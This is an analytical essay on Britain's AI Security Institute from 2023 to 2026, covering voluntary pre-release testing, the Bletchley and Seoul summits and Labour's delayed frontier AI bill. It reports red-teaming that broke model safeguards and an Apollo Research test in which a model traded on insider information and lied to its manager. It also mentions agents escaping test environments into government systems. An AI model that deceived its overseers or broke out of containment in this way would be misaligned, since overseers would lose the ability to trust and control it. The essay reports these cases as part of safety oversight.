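# Britain's AI Security Institute and the pursuit of economic growth, 2023–2026, compared with Canada, France and Japan

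## What the institute does and how to judge whether oversight grew stronger or weaker

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable artificial intelligence systems for severe dangers, studies ways to reduce those dangers, and reports its findings to ministers and to the companies that build the systems. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. Over the same period ministers came to treat AI as one of Britain's best hopes for economic growth, and they courted the companies whose products the institute examines. Some people who follow British AI policy credit the growth policy with much of the institute's money, staff and standing, while others blame it for Britain still having no law on the most powerful systems three years on.

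### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers train these models on huge amounts of text, code and other data, rather than writing them line by line, and then run experiments to find out what they can do. Only a handful of companies work at this level. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all let the institute examine models before release under voluntary agreements, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026.

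The abilities that make an AI model valuable can also make it dangerous, since a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank's engineers can find the same flaw for a thief. When ministers set up the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) named four areas for its tests in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The first was misuse, meaning help with cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, or large-scale disinformation. The second was harm to society, such as manipulation and discrimination. The third was safeguards, the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The fourth was loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. To assess this risk, testers look for a model's ability to deceive the people in charge, copy itself unaided,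 adapt when humans try to intervene, and help build more powerful AI.

In 2023 the department conceded that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising". Those risks have since become harder to dismiss. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents, models that act through tools such as web browsers, had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

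To protect the public from such harms, a government has to find out about them and then limit them. Frontier-risk oversight consists of both tasks. The institute does the first, but can only use persuasion to do the second.

### How a test works

In its first months the institute could not examine every new model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power had gone into training and how widely available the model would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Once the developer has granted access, the testers can use four main techniques.

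Testers can start with a bank of computer-scored questions. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models the institute studied rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores are crude but quick, and they help testers decide where to send human experts. Those experts then red-team the model, which means they act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards. In an early exercise with the British company Faculty AI, simple prompting broke one model's safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.

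Human uplift studies measure how much further a malicious person would get with the model than with an ordinary web search. The institute's early finding was that in many cases the two gave about the same level of information. In some, the model had an advantage because it could coach a user and troubleshoot, though it was also often wrong.

The testers assess AI agents by observing them in simulated environments. Apollo Research, a partner organisation, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, had a simulated colleague warn it of bankruptcy, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. The institute cautioned that one demonstration does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

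Those results describe the models of 2023, which far more capable ones have replaced. Weaknesses in safeguards have persisted, however. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), by May 2026 the testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The institute gives its findings first to the developer. In a written answer in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI, told Parliament that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the weaknesses before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute also briefs ministers, the security agencies and allied governments, but it publishes only some of its findings. It keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model to pass its tests, and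 it withholds results that involve trade secrets or national security.

### Why a testing body is not a regulator

A regulator enforces law. It can demand documents, set conditions, fine a company and, in some industries, forbid a product until the maker has shown that it is safe. Britain regulates medicines this way. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, raised the comparison with Narayan and suggested that AI had no such prior approval regime (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than like medicine. Existing laws on data protection and equality apply to AI, regulators mostly check compliance after release, and the institute studies the models before release.

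Suppose the testers find that a forthcoming model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous pathogen. They can tell the company and a minister. The company may then strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch, or release the model anyway because its own tests were more reassuring. The institute cannot overrule the company or insist on seeing its next model. Ministers set these limits at the outset. The founding paper of 2023 said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Three years later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when government and company assessments of a model differ.

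People disagree about whether to change this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* gives the standard reply that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it took on regulatory duties. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the Tony Blair Institute also wanted a narrow law on frontier AI safety, and Parliament could give the powers to one body and leave the testing with another. The main disagreement among most participants is whether Britain can risk using compulsion at all.

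### What a middle power wants from the laboratories

That worry comes from Britain's position as a middle power in AI, a country with real influence on the technology that is neither the United States nor China. American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. If the laboratories stopped cooperating, the institute would have little to test before release.

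Ministers also want productivity and hardware from the same companies. OECD estimates cited by the Commons committee would mean up to £38 billion of additional output a year. In July 2026 Narayan told that committee's predecessor, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that Britain would secure foreign chips, spread its purchases among suppliers, and build up a few specialities in which other countries would come to need it, rather than spend huge sums of public money on its own frontier language model. He had negotiated for 100,000 AI processors. The government's "AI growth zones", areas with faster planning permission for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. The committee's chair observed that many of the beneficiaries were American.

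This is industrial strategy, in which a government uses money, land, energy or lighter rules to build up chosen industries. One of its aims is "sovereign AI", meaning computing power, models and companies that a country can count on without another state's permission. Britain is some way from that. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, found that foreign cloud providers own and operate the great majority of the computing infrastructure in Britain, and could make it unusable by restricting access. Britain also depends on foreign models. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user until 1 July, which the University of Surrey called unprecedented.

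So the government has to ask, as a favour, to test the models of companies from which it also wants data centres, chips and jobs. Ministers who press hard for the tests put those benefits at some risk, or may believe that they do.

### Strengthening or dilution

One can argue from these facts that industrial strategy strengthens oversight. A country with a lively AI industry has more people who can test models and more computers to test them on. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion, which ministers have promoted as a way to seize the benefits of AI. Companies with offices and customers in Britain have reasons to stay on good terms with its government. Testing may also become a business. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026)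 credits the firms and think tanks around the institute with 12,500 jobs, cites a government estimate that the domestic industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and calls for AISI to anchor it. Finally, security concerns can persuade the Treasury to spend more. The autumn 2026 Budget set aside £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

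All this rests on the belief, which Narayan has expressed, that people will adopt AI only if they think it safe, so growth and safety mostly coincide. This is partly right, but it applies to some dangers better than others. A firm that wants payroll software will pay for evidence that the software is accurate and secure, but it has much less reason to pay to find out whether a model could evade its developers' control.

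The opposite hypothesis is that industrial strategy weakens oversight. Ministers who fear losing investment delay legislation. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker explained British reluctance this way, saying that the country "fears impeding growth and points to Europe" as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Without a law, the testers depend on company goodwill, which gives them a motive to soften findings or leave a company's refusal unmentioned. Conflicts of interest may follow. A Lords committee warned in 2024 of regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the industry they oversee. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the same committee also thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, and that the government should do more to boost opportunity so that Britain would not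 come to depend on overseas firms. Lastly, the institute's remit may narrow towards dangers that do not embarrass the industry.

Both hypotheses can be true at once. A government that wants an AI industry could, for that reason, both double the institute's budget and refuse to give it any legal powers. A single verdict on oversight would hide this, so it is better to judge each part of oversight separately.

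### Five tests

| Test | Question | Sign of stronger oversight | Sign of weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Which risks does the body cover? | Published work on more of the severe risks | A severe risk disappears from its research |
| Resources | What money, staff and computing power does it have? | Budgets and technical staff keep pace with the models | Cuts, departures, or growth far behind the industry's |
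| Access | Which models does it see, and how early? | More developers, earlier and deeper access | Refusals, delays, access only after release |
| Legal power | What can it or another public body compel? | A law in force that requires access, reports or a halt | Promises in place of law, or the repeal of a duty |
| Independence | Can it displease companies and ministers? | Public findings that are awkward for either | Funding, staffing or command that gives either a hold over it |

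To judge whether the institute's remit has changed, observers need to look at the work its staff do and publish, because a change of name proves nothing by itself. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* treats the change from "Safety" to "Security" as a narrowing of the institute's task, but the institute's list of research areas under the new name still includes control, alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and the ability of models to copy themselves.

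The £500 million in the Budget covers much besides testing, so it cannot be used to measure the institute's resources. Its staff grew from two dozen researchers in early 2024 to more than 100, but this growth should be compared with the growth in what they must examine.

Access is the hardest test to apply from outside. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but that total doesn't show which models the institute never had access to. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given early access to their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government gave no running commentary (Parallel Parliament). The evidence on access is therefore fragmentary, and comes from companies' own documents, ministers' boasts and leaks to the press.

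Legal power, by contrast, is easy to check, because it exists only if an Act in force grants it. A memorandum of understanding (a signed statement of intended cooperation) creates no legal obligation, so it does not count as legal power here, even if it is useful for access.

The institute's independence depends on its ties to both industry and government. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, its chief scientist has worked in the leading laboratories, and its chair is a technology investor. People without such backgrounds could hardly do the job, but these backgrounds also create ties to the industry. In early 2026 Narayan, the Minister for AI Opportunities, also answered to Parliament for the testing. The institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, which separates it from a ministry responsible for promoting technology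 but brings it closer to the Prime Minister.

Even if oversight changes on one of these tests, the cause may be unclear. If ministers announce an American investment one month and shelve a bill the next, the investment may be the reason, but so may a crowded parliamentary timetable, pressure from Washington, or doubt about what the bill should contain. Stronger evidence would be a minister or official giving growth as the reason, or a record of a company requesting a concession and then receiving it. Some changes have causes outside British policy. In September 2026 the White House asked the laboratories to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. British industrial strategy did not directly cause either change, although it may have affected Britain's bargaining power. Canada,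 France and Japan have also set out to build AI industries, under different laws and with different institutions, so a weakness that appears only in Britain is unlikely to come from the pursuit of growth alone.

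## 2023 to mid-2024: the Bletchley summit and the founding of the institute

The institute grew out of an economic programme. In September 2021, two years before Britain set out to test frontier models, the Conservative government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Its goals were more discoveries made and commercialised in Britain, the greatest possible gain in growth and productivity from AI, and the world's most trusted and "pro-innovation" system for governing it. Ministers noted that Britain had ranked third for private investment in AI companies in 2020, behind the United States and China, and that it could write its own rules now that it had left the European Union.

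A short passage near the end covered severe risk. The government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It assigned the Office for AI, its AI policy unit, to coordinate work on such risks across government.

### The white paper of March 2023

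Eighteen months later ministers turned the strategy into regulatory policy in a white paper (a formal statement of government plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). In its foreword Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said the government did not at first intend to introduce new legislation, because acting too early would risk "undue burdens on businesses". Existing regulators would instead apply five principles to AI within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. They would have no legal duty to do so. The government expected to add a duty to "have due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, but said it might drop the idea if the voluntary version worked.

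Donelan also called the approach a strong incentive for overseas AI businesses to set up in Britain. Here the responsible minister gave growth as a reason for not legislating, and did so in an official document, which is unusually direct evidence. But companies had also told officials that the existing patchwork of rules created uncertainty and deterred investors, so ministers promised more central coordination as well as fewer burdens.

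The white paper focused on uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that summarises an article poses different risks from one that gives medical advice, so Donelan wanted each regulator to judge the risks in its own sector. This works tolerably well for a diagnostic tool or an insurance product, but badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen, because no sector's regulator is responsible for the model. Officials saw this problem and proposed a central function to track risks that fell between regulators, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence and threats to biosecurity. In the same passage, the UK government wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". By September the department had set up this function, which could monitor risks but could not order developers to address them.

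### A taskforce changes its purpose

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large multi-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and the government would soon call the most capable of them frontier AI. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a body that would spend mainly on infrastructure for foundation models and on public procurement. This was meant to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and create openings for domestic firms, with the first pilots in public services within six months. Officials cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. They presented safety as a condition of success, since businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

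The emphasis moved over the next five months. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of three laboratories in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary steps the laboratories were considering. The three executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and said "the pace of development was surprising even to them". The newspaper traced the institute's origin to this meeting. That is plausible, but Sunak also hoped these companies would expand in Britain. Two days later he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet,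 and they discussed opportunities for growth in the industry, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

Sunak publicly combined the two aims in his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023. He told technology businesses that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology companies, and listed tax, visa and stock-market reforms to that end. He then announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, and that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He wanted the country to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. His government had declined to write any such regulation three months earlier, so the remark makes most sense as a bid to host the discussions,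 the experts and the companies.

Six days after the speech he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair the Taskforce, whose main job in the coming months would now be safety research for the summit. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records that he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. One of these was an early stake in Anthropic. The sale removed his most direct conflict of interest but cost him a great deal of money. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and reported in May 2026 that it might soon reach $900 billion.

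When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one person with experience of frontier AI research, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. On 7 September, Hogarth reported that the team had since gained researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal of Oxford had agreed to direct the research. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Partner organisations would study whether models could copy themselves and how they might be used in cyberattacks. Also on 7 September, the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on risk.

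The team kept its economic duties after the change of name. Twelve days later Donelan told Parliament that it would develop safety research, strengthen British AI capability and put frontier models to use in public services (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). The same people, a few dozen at most, were therefore to both examine the leading models and help the state buy and build them. The government separated these jobs only in November, when the research team became the AI Safety Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work on public-sector uses and national capability for its own policy staff. The separation made the testers more independent, although one Secretary of State was still responsible for both groups.

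The growth programme therefore supplied the money before ministers decided to spend it on testing. It is impossible to know whether the Treasury would have provided £100 million for a safety laboratory proposed on its own merits, but in April 2023 that would have been a harder request than a fund for productivity and British technology.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Sunak had invited China against advice to exclude it, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

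On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The signatories recognised that AI offered large benefits but could also do serious harm, especially through misuse and loss of control. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigned developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous abilities. The text creates no duty that a court could enforce. Its value was diplomatic, because the United States and China had both signed the same description of the problem.

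The next day a smaller group discussed testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, including Canada, France and Japan but not China. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral AI. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He said that the companies had also agreed to deepen Britain's access to their models, and that the institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before they launched in 2024.

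The companies had accepted a statement issued by the summit's chair. It left them to decide which models to hand over, how early, for how long and with how much technical detail, and it did not settle what would happen if testers found something alarming. The laboratories had promised the Taskforce access to their models, but in the institute's founding paper the department wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. The chair left more ambitious policies to later summits, which South Korea and France agreed to host. Delegates also agreed to nominate experts for an international report on the science of AI safety. Bengio would chair it and the institute would provide its secretariat, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

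By most contemporary accounts, the meeting was a success for Britain. The Institute for Government, a think tank, agreed in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, noting that nobody could have counted on concrete announcements beforehand. It added that much remained to do at home on privacy, bias and misinformation.

### The institute's first remit and money

Under its founding paper, the institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Besides testing and research, it was to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its scope covered both AI safety and AI security. The department defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harms. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and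 disruption. A later government used "security" in a broader sense when it added the word to the institute's name.

The institute's funding was more conditional than ministers' speeches suggested. Sunak described the £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country provided. After that, the department promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year until the end of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement". The institute also received priority use of the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers that the government was building for researchers and industry. The industrial programme helped the institute directly here, because few safety bodies could have bought such machines themselves.

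The companies warmly supported the institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes statements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection and Amazon Web Services and from senior executives of Meta and Microsoft. Amodei wrote that governments had to be able to measure what models can do in order to manage AI's risks. The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British start-ups, also welcomed the institute, and hoped ministers would act on talent, computing and investment too. Germany's government said only that it was taking note with interest. The companies' enthusiasm may have been sincere, but they risked little by expressing it, since the institute had no power over them.

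### Why Sunak would not legislate

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) had set out his reasoning at the Royal Society in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He first warned of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and, in what he called the most unlikely but extreme cases, loss of control. He said that only the developers were testing AI for safety, and that they had reasons to hurry and should not mark "their own homework". He concluded that the state must build its own expertise, but he rejected giving that expertise legal force and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

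His first reason was that innovation was a hallmark of the British economy, so the government would always presume in its favour. His second was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he repeated both points when asked about the decision afterwards, and said that encouraging innovation had historically served Britain well. The CBI, which represents large employers, welcomed the decision the same day.

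The argument that the government knew too little to legislate has some force. In 2023 there were no settled methods for measuring a model's dangerous abilities, and a law that fixed thresholds then might have become outdated. But this is a much stronger objection to detailed safety standards than to a duty to give testers access or to report results, which would have helped the government learn what it said it did not know. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the American government. Britain could have asked Parliament for something similar. The institute's purpose was to supply the missing knowledge, so the argument would lose its force as the institute succeeded, but ministers could still invoke the presumption in favour of innovation however much the testers learned.

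In February 2024 the government answered the consultation on its white paper. In the response, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate for the challenges AI posed, once the risks were better understood. It did not commit to a bill or a date.

Sunak thought that leading in safe AI would bring Britain more jobs and investment. "The future of AI is safe AI," he said at the Royal Society. He noted that the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters, that it had what he called the most pro-investment tax regime, and that almost a billion pounds was going into a new supercomputer. Hosting the summit was part of this pitch. It brought the heads of the leading companies to Britain, where the government took their warnings seriously and wrote no laws about their products. Sunak, who became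 an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic after leaving office, did not present this as a trade, and no document from the period shows that a company made its access conditional on the absence of a law. The government had already promised in its white paper not to legislate, so the companies did not need to ask for this.

### Was Bletchley too narrow?

Much of the criticism was that the government worried about the wrong dangers. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that ministers dwelt on catastrophic but speculative risks at the expense of harms AI was already causing. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko doubted the value of concentrating on the long term and warned that extrapolation "is a very inexact process". After the summit, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy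 of Medical Sciences, 2023), issued by four national academies, asked governments to address both AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods and longer-term worries about human survival. The CBI (2023), a business group, wanted leadership on frontier risks matched by immediate help with governing and adopting AI, which it thought could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030.

Sunak replied mainly by denying that the agenda was narrow. In his closing address he said that delegates had examined everything from bias and misinformation to misuse and loss of control, and the founding paper put discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy among the institute's first priorities. Donelan's statement to Parliament in September supports the critics somewhat more, because it limits the summit to risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse. That limit was defensible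 for a two-day meeting, since other international bodies were already working on bias and privacy and hardly any government had studied frontier risks. The objection was stronger against domestic policy, where the white paper had left present harms to regulators without giving them new powers. British law put no new duties on the companies in either case.

### The first test of voluntary access

The AI Safety Institute grew quickly by government standards. In its third progress report, early in 2024, it said it had 23 technical researchers, aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and Jade Leung had become chief technology officer.

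It was less clear whether the companies were doing what they had agreed to do. The Financial Times reported in February that leading developers were pressing the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. In April Politico reported that, of the main laboratories, only Google DeepMind had given anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a good idea but very difficult to carry out. The companies' practical concerns were reasonable, since a delay of a few weeks matters when developers are competing to launch, and the institute's methods were new. But the reports showed how little the Bletchley statement had secured. Five months after a summit at which ten companies had endorsed testing before release, the government could not say publicly which of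 them had submitted a model, and it could not compel the others to do so.

In May the institute published its first full round of results, on five large language models that it did not name. Several answered expert-level questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. Several also solved simple hacking exercises of the kind set for secondary-school pupils, but they struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short software tasks as agents, but none could plan and carry out a long series of steps. Basic attacks broke the safeguards on all five models. Keeping the names secret protected the institute's relations with the developers, but it meant that customers and Parliament could not use the results to judge which companies were careful.

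At the same time the institute announced that it would open an office in San Francisco that summer. It wanted to recruit from the world's largest pool of AI researchers and to work closer to the laboratories, since its testing depended on their goodwill. The move also showed the limits of Sunak's hope of making Britain the geographical home of the field, because the companies' research remained in California and the institute had to go there.

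### Seoul and the network of institutes

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were longer and more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the main American laboratories. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would use the framework to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models' risks below that level, and undertake not to develop or release a model if it could not.

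That last promise went further than any law then in force in Britain. But every company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and no public body could penalise a signatory that published late, published something vague or changed its mind. The commitments did give outsiders a text they could hold the companies to, which the Bletchley statement had not.

Ten countries and the European Union, the same group that had joined the testing session at Bletchley, also signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Britain had founded the first institute, the United States and Japan had followed, and other members, including Canada and France, were setting up or designating their own. The members planned to share methods and run joint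 tests so that developers would not face different tests in each country. In late 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done.

The American institute was the most important partner for access because most of the companies were American. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing, and in August the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024, about four weeks after the model's public launch. Anthropic had given both governments the early access that Sunak had promised a year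 before, and the institutes had tested the model for a limited period before its October launch. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The British team found that publicly known techniques routinely got past most of the safeguards it tried.

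## July 2024 to January 2025: Labour's growth plan and the postponed AI law

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, *Change* (2024), Labour made a promise that Sunak had refused to make: "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge appeared in the chapter on economic growth, in a passage headed "Driving innovation", close to promises to support the AI sector, remove planning barriers to data centres and set up an office to speed up regulators' approvals. Sunak had treated a law on frontier AI as harmful to growth, but Labour included one in its growth programme, and ministers defended it in those terms for the next six months.

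### What the bill was meant to do

In February 2024, while Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle proposed a statutory code that would oblige AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the election, also wanted to put the institute on "a statutory footing", the newsletter Transformer noted the day after the vote.

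The government used the King's Speech on 17 July, which announces the laws it means to pass, to say that it intended to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Lawyers at Bird & Bird found no detail in the speech or its briefing notes, and Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* pointed out that there was no specific AI bill.

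Kyle added some detail on 26 July in a written statement, which the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) reproduces. The law would cover only the few developers of the most powerful models and give the institute a permanent remit. He said he would launch a consultation "shortly". His reasons were largely economic. He said the law would end regulatory uncertainty for developers, strengthen public trust and raise business confidence. In the same statement he commissioned a plan for AI and growth.

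By November Kyle was promising to legislate the following year. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that the leading developers needed a legal obligation, Tech Monitor reported. The bill would also make the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from his department. At the time the institute was a team inside the department, and ministers could redirect or close it on their own. If an Act set out its functions, ministers would have to go back to Parliament to remove them.

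The same month, a minister repeated the commitment in the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The minister said the law would build on the promises companies had made at Bletchley and Seoul, while existing regulators would continue to deal with firms that merely used AI. The law firm RPC explained in *The UK's new AI Bill* that legal force was needed because companies could abandon their voluntary commitments whenever that became commercially beneficial.

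Kyle assured technology firms that he would not bring forward a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which members of Parliament attach unrelated measures, Computing reported. In December he told lawmakers that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing under the law than under the voluntary arrangement, and that he wanted to avoid "over-regulation", according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024).

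A bill that only made the Seoul promises enforceable would have been modest, since each company would still have set its own limits on risk. It could still have given the institute a right to see models before release, which the institute has never had. The bill's modesty also weakens the main economic objection to it, because a company already keeping its promises had little to lose.

### The growth mission and the cancelled computers

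Keir Starmer's government called economic growth its "number one mission" in its *Plan for Change*, published on 5 December 2024, and aimed for the highest sustained growth in the G7. According to Full Fact's *The Labour government's plans for growth*, the economy had grown by 0.1% in 2023 and forecasters expected 0.8% for 2024, well below the 2.5% a year Starmer had spoken of.

He also had little public money to close the gap. The Treasury had forecast a £22 billion overspend for the current year in an audit, net financial debt was above 80% of national income, and ministers had committed to funding day-to-day spending from revenue. They had a reason not to annoy investors, because they needed private money for much of what they wanted to build. By January, companies had announced more than £25 billion for new data centres since the election.

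The squeeze first affected computing. In August 2024 the government shelved £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier, the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. An "exascale" supercomputer at Edinburgh University, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, accounted for £800 million. The other £500 million would have enlarged the AI Research Resource, the network of public supercomputers to which the institute had priority access. The department said that the previous government had never allocated the money. A separate £300 million for the network was already in place and went ahead, according to The Herald.

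TechRadar's *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan* quotes the official explanation, "difficult and necessary spending decisions" in the face of unfunded commitments. Nothing suggests that safety testing was a factor. But the institute relied on computers built for industry and universities, so the cut in industrial spending affected it too, although nobody had decided to cut testing. It kept its existing access but lost the prospect of a larger network.

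### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, wrote the growth plan. He had represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit, and he soon took a post advising Starmer. His report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. Ministers replied the same day. They agreed with 47 and partly agreed with two, on a British media dataset for training AI and on visas. On the remaining one, about copyright, they said a consultation was under way.

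Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He argued that underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting. Spending on data centres and skills would be worthwhile even if AI progressed slowly, he reasoned, but if it progressed quickly, a country without its own AI industry could be subject to decisions made abroad. He cited an estimate, from a study of Google's impact in Britain, that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

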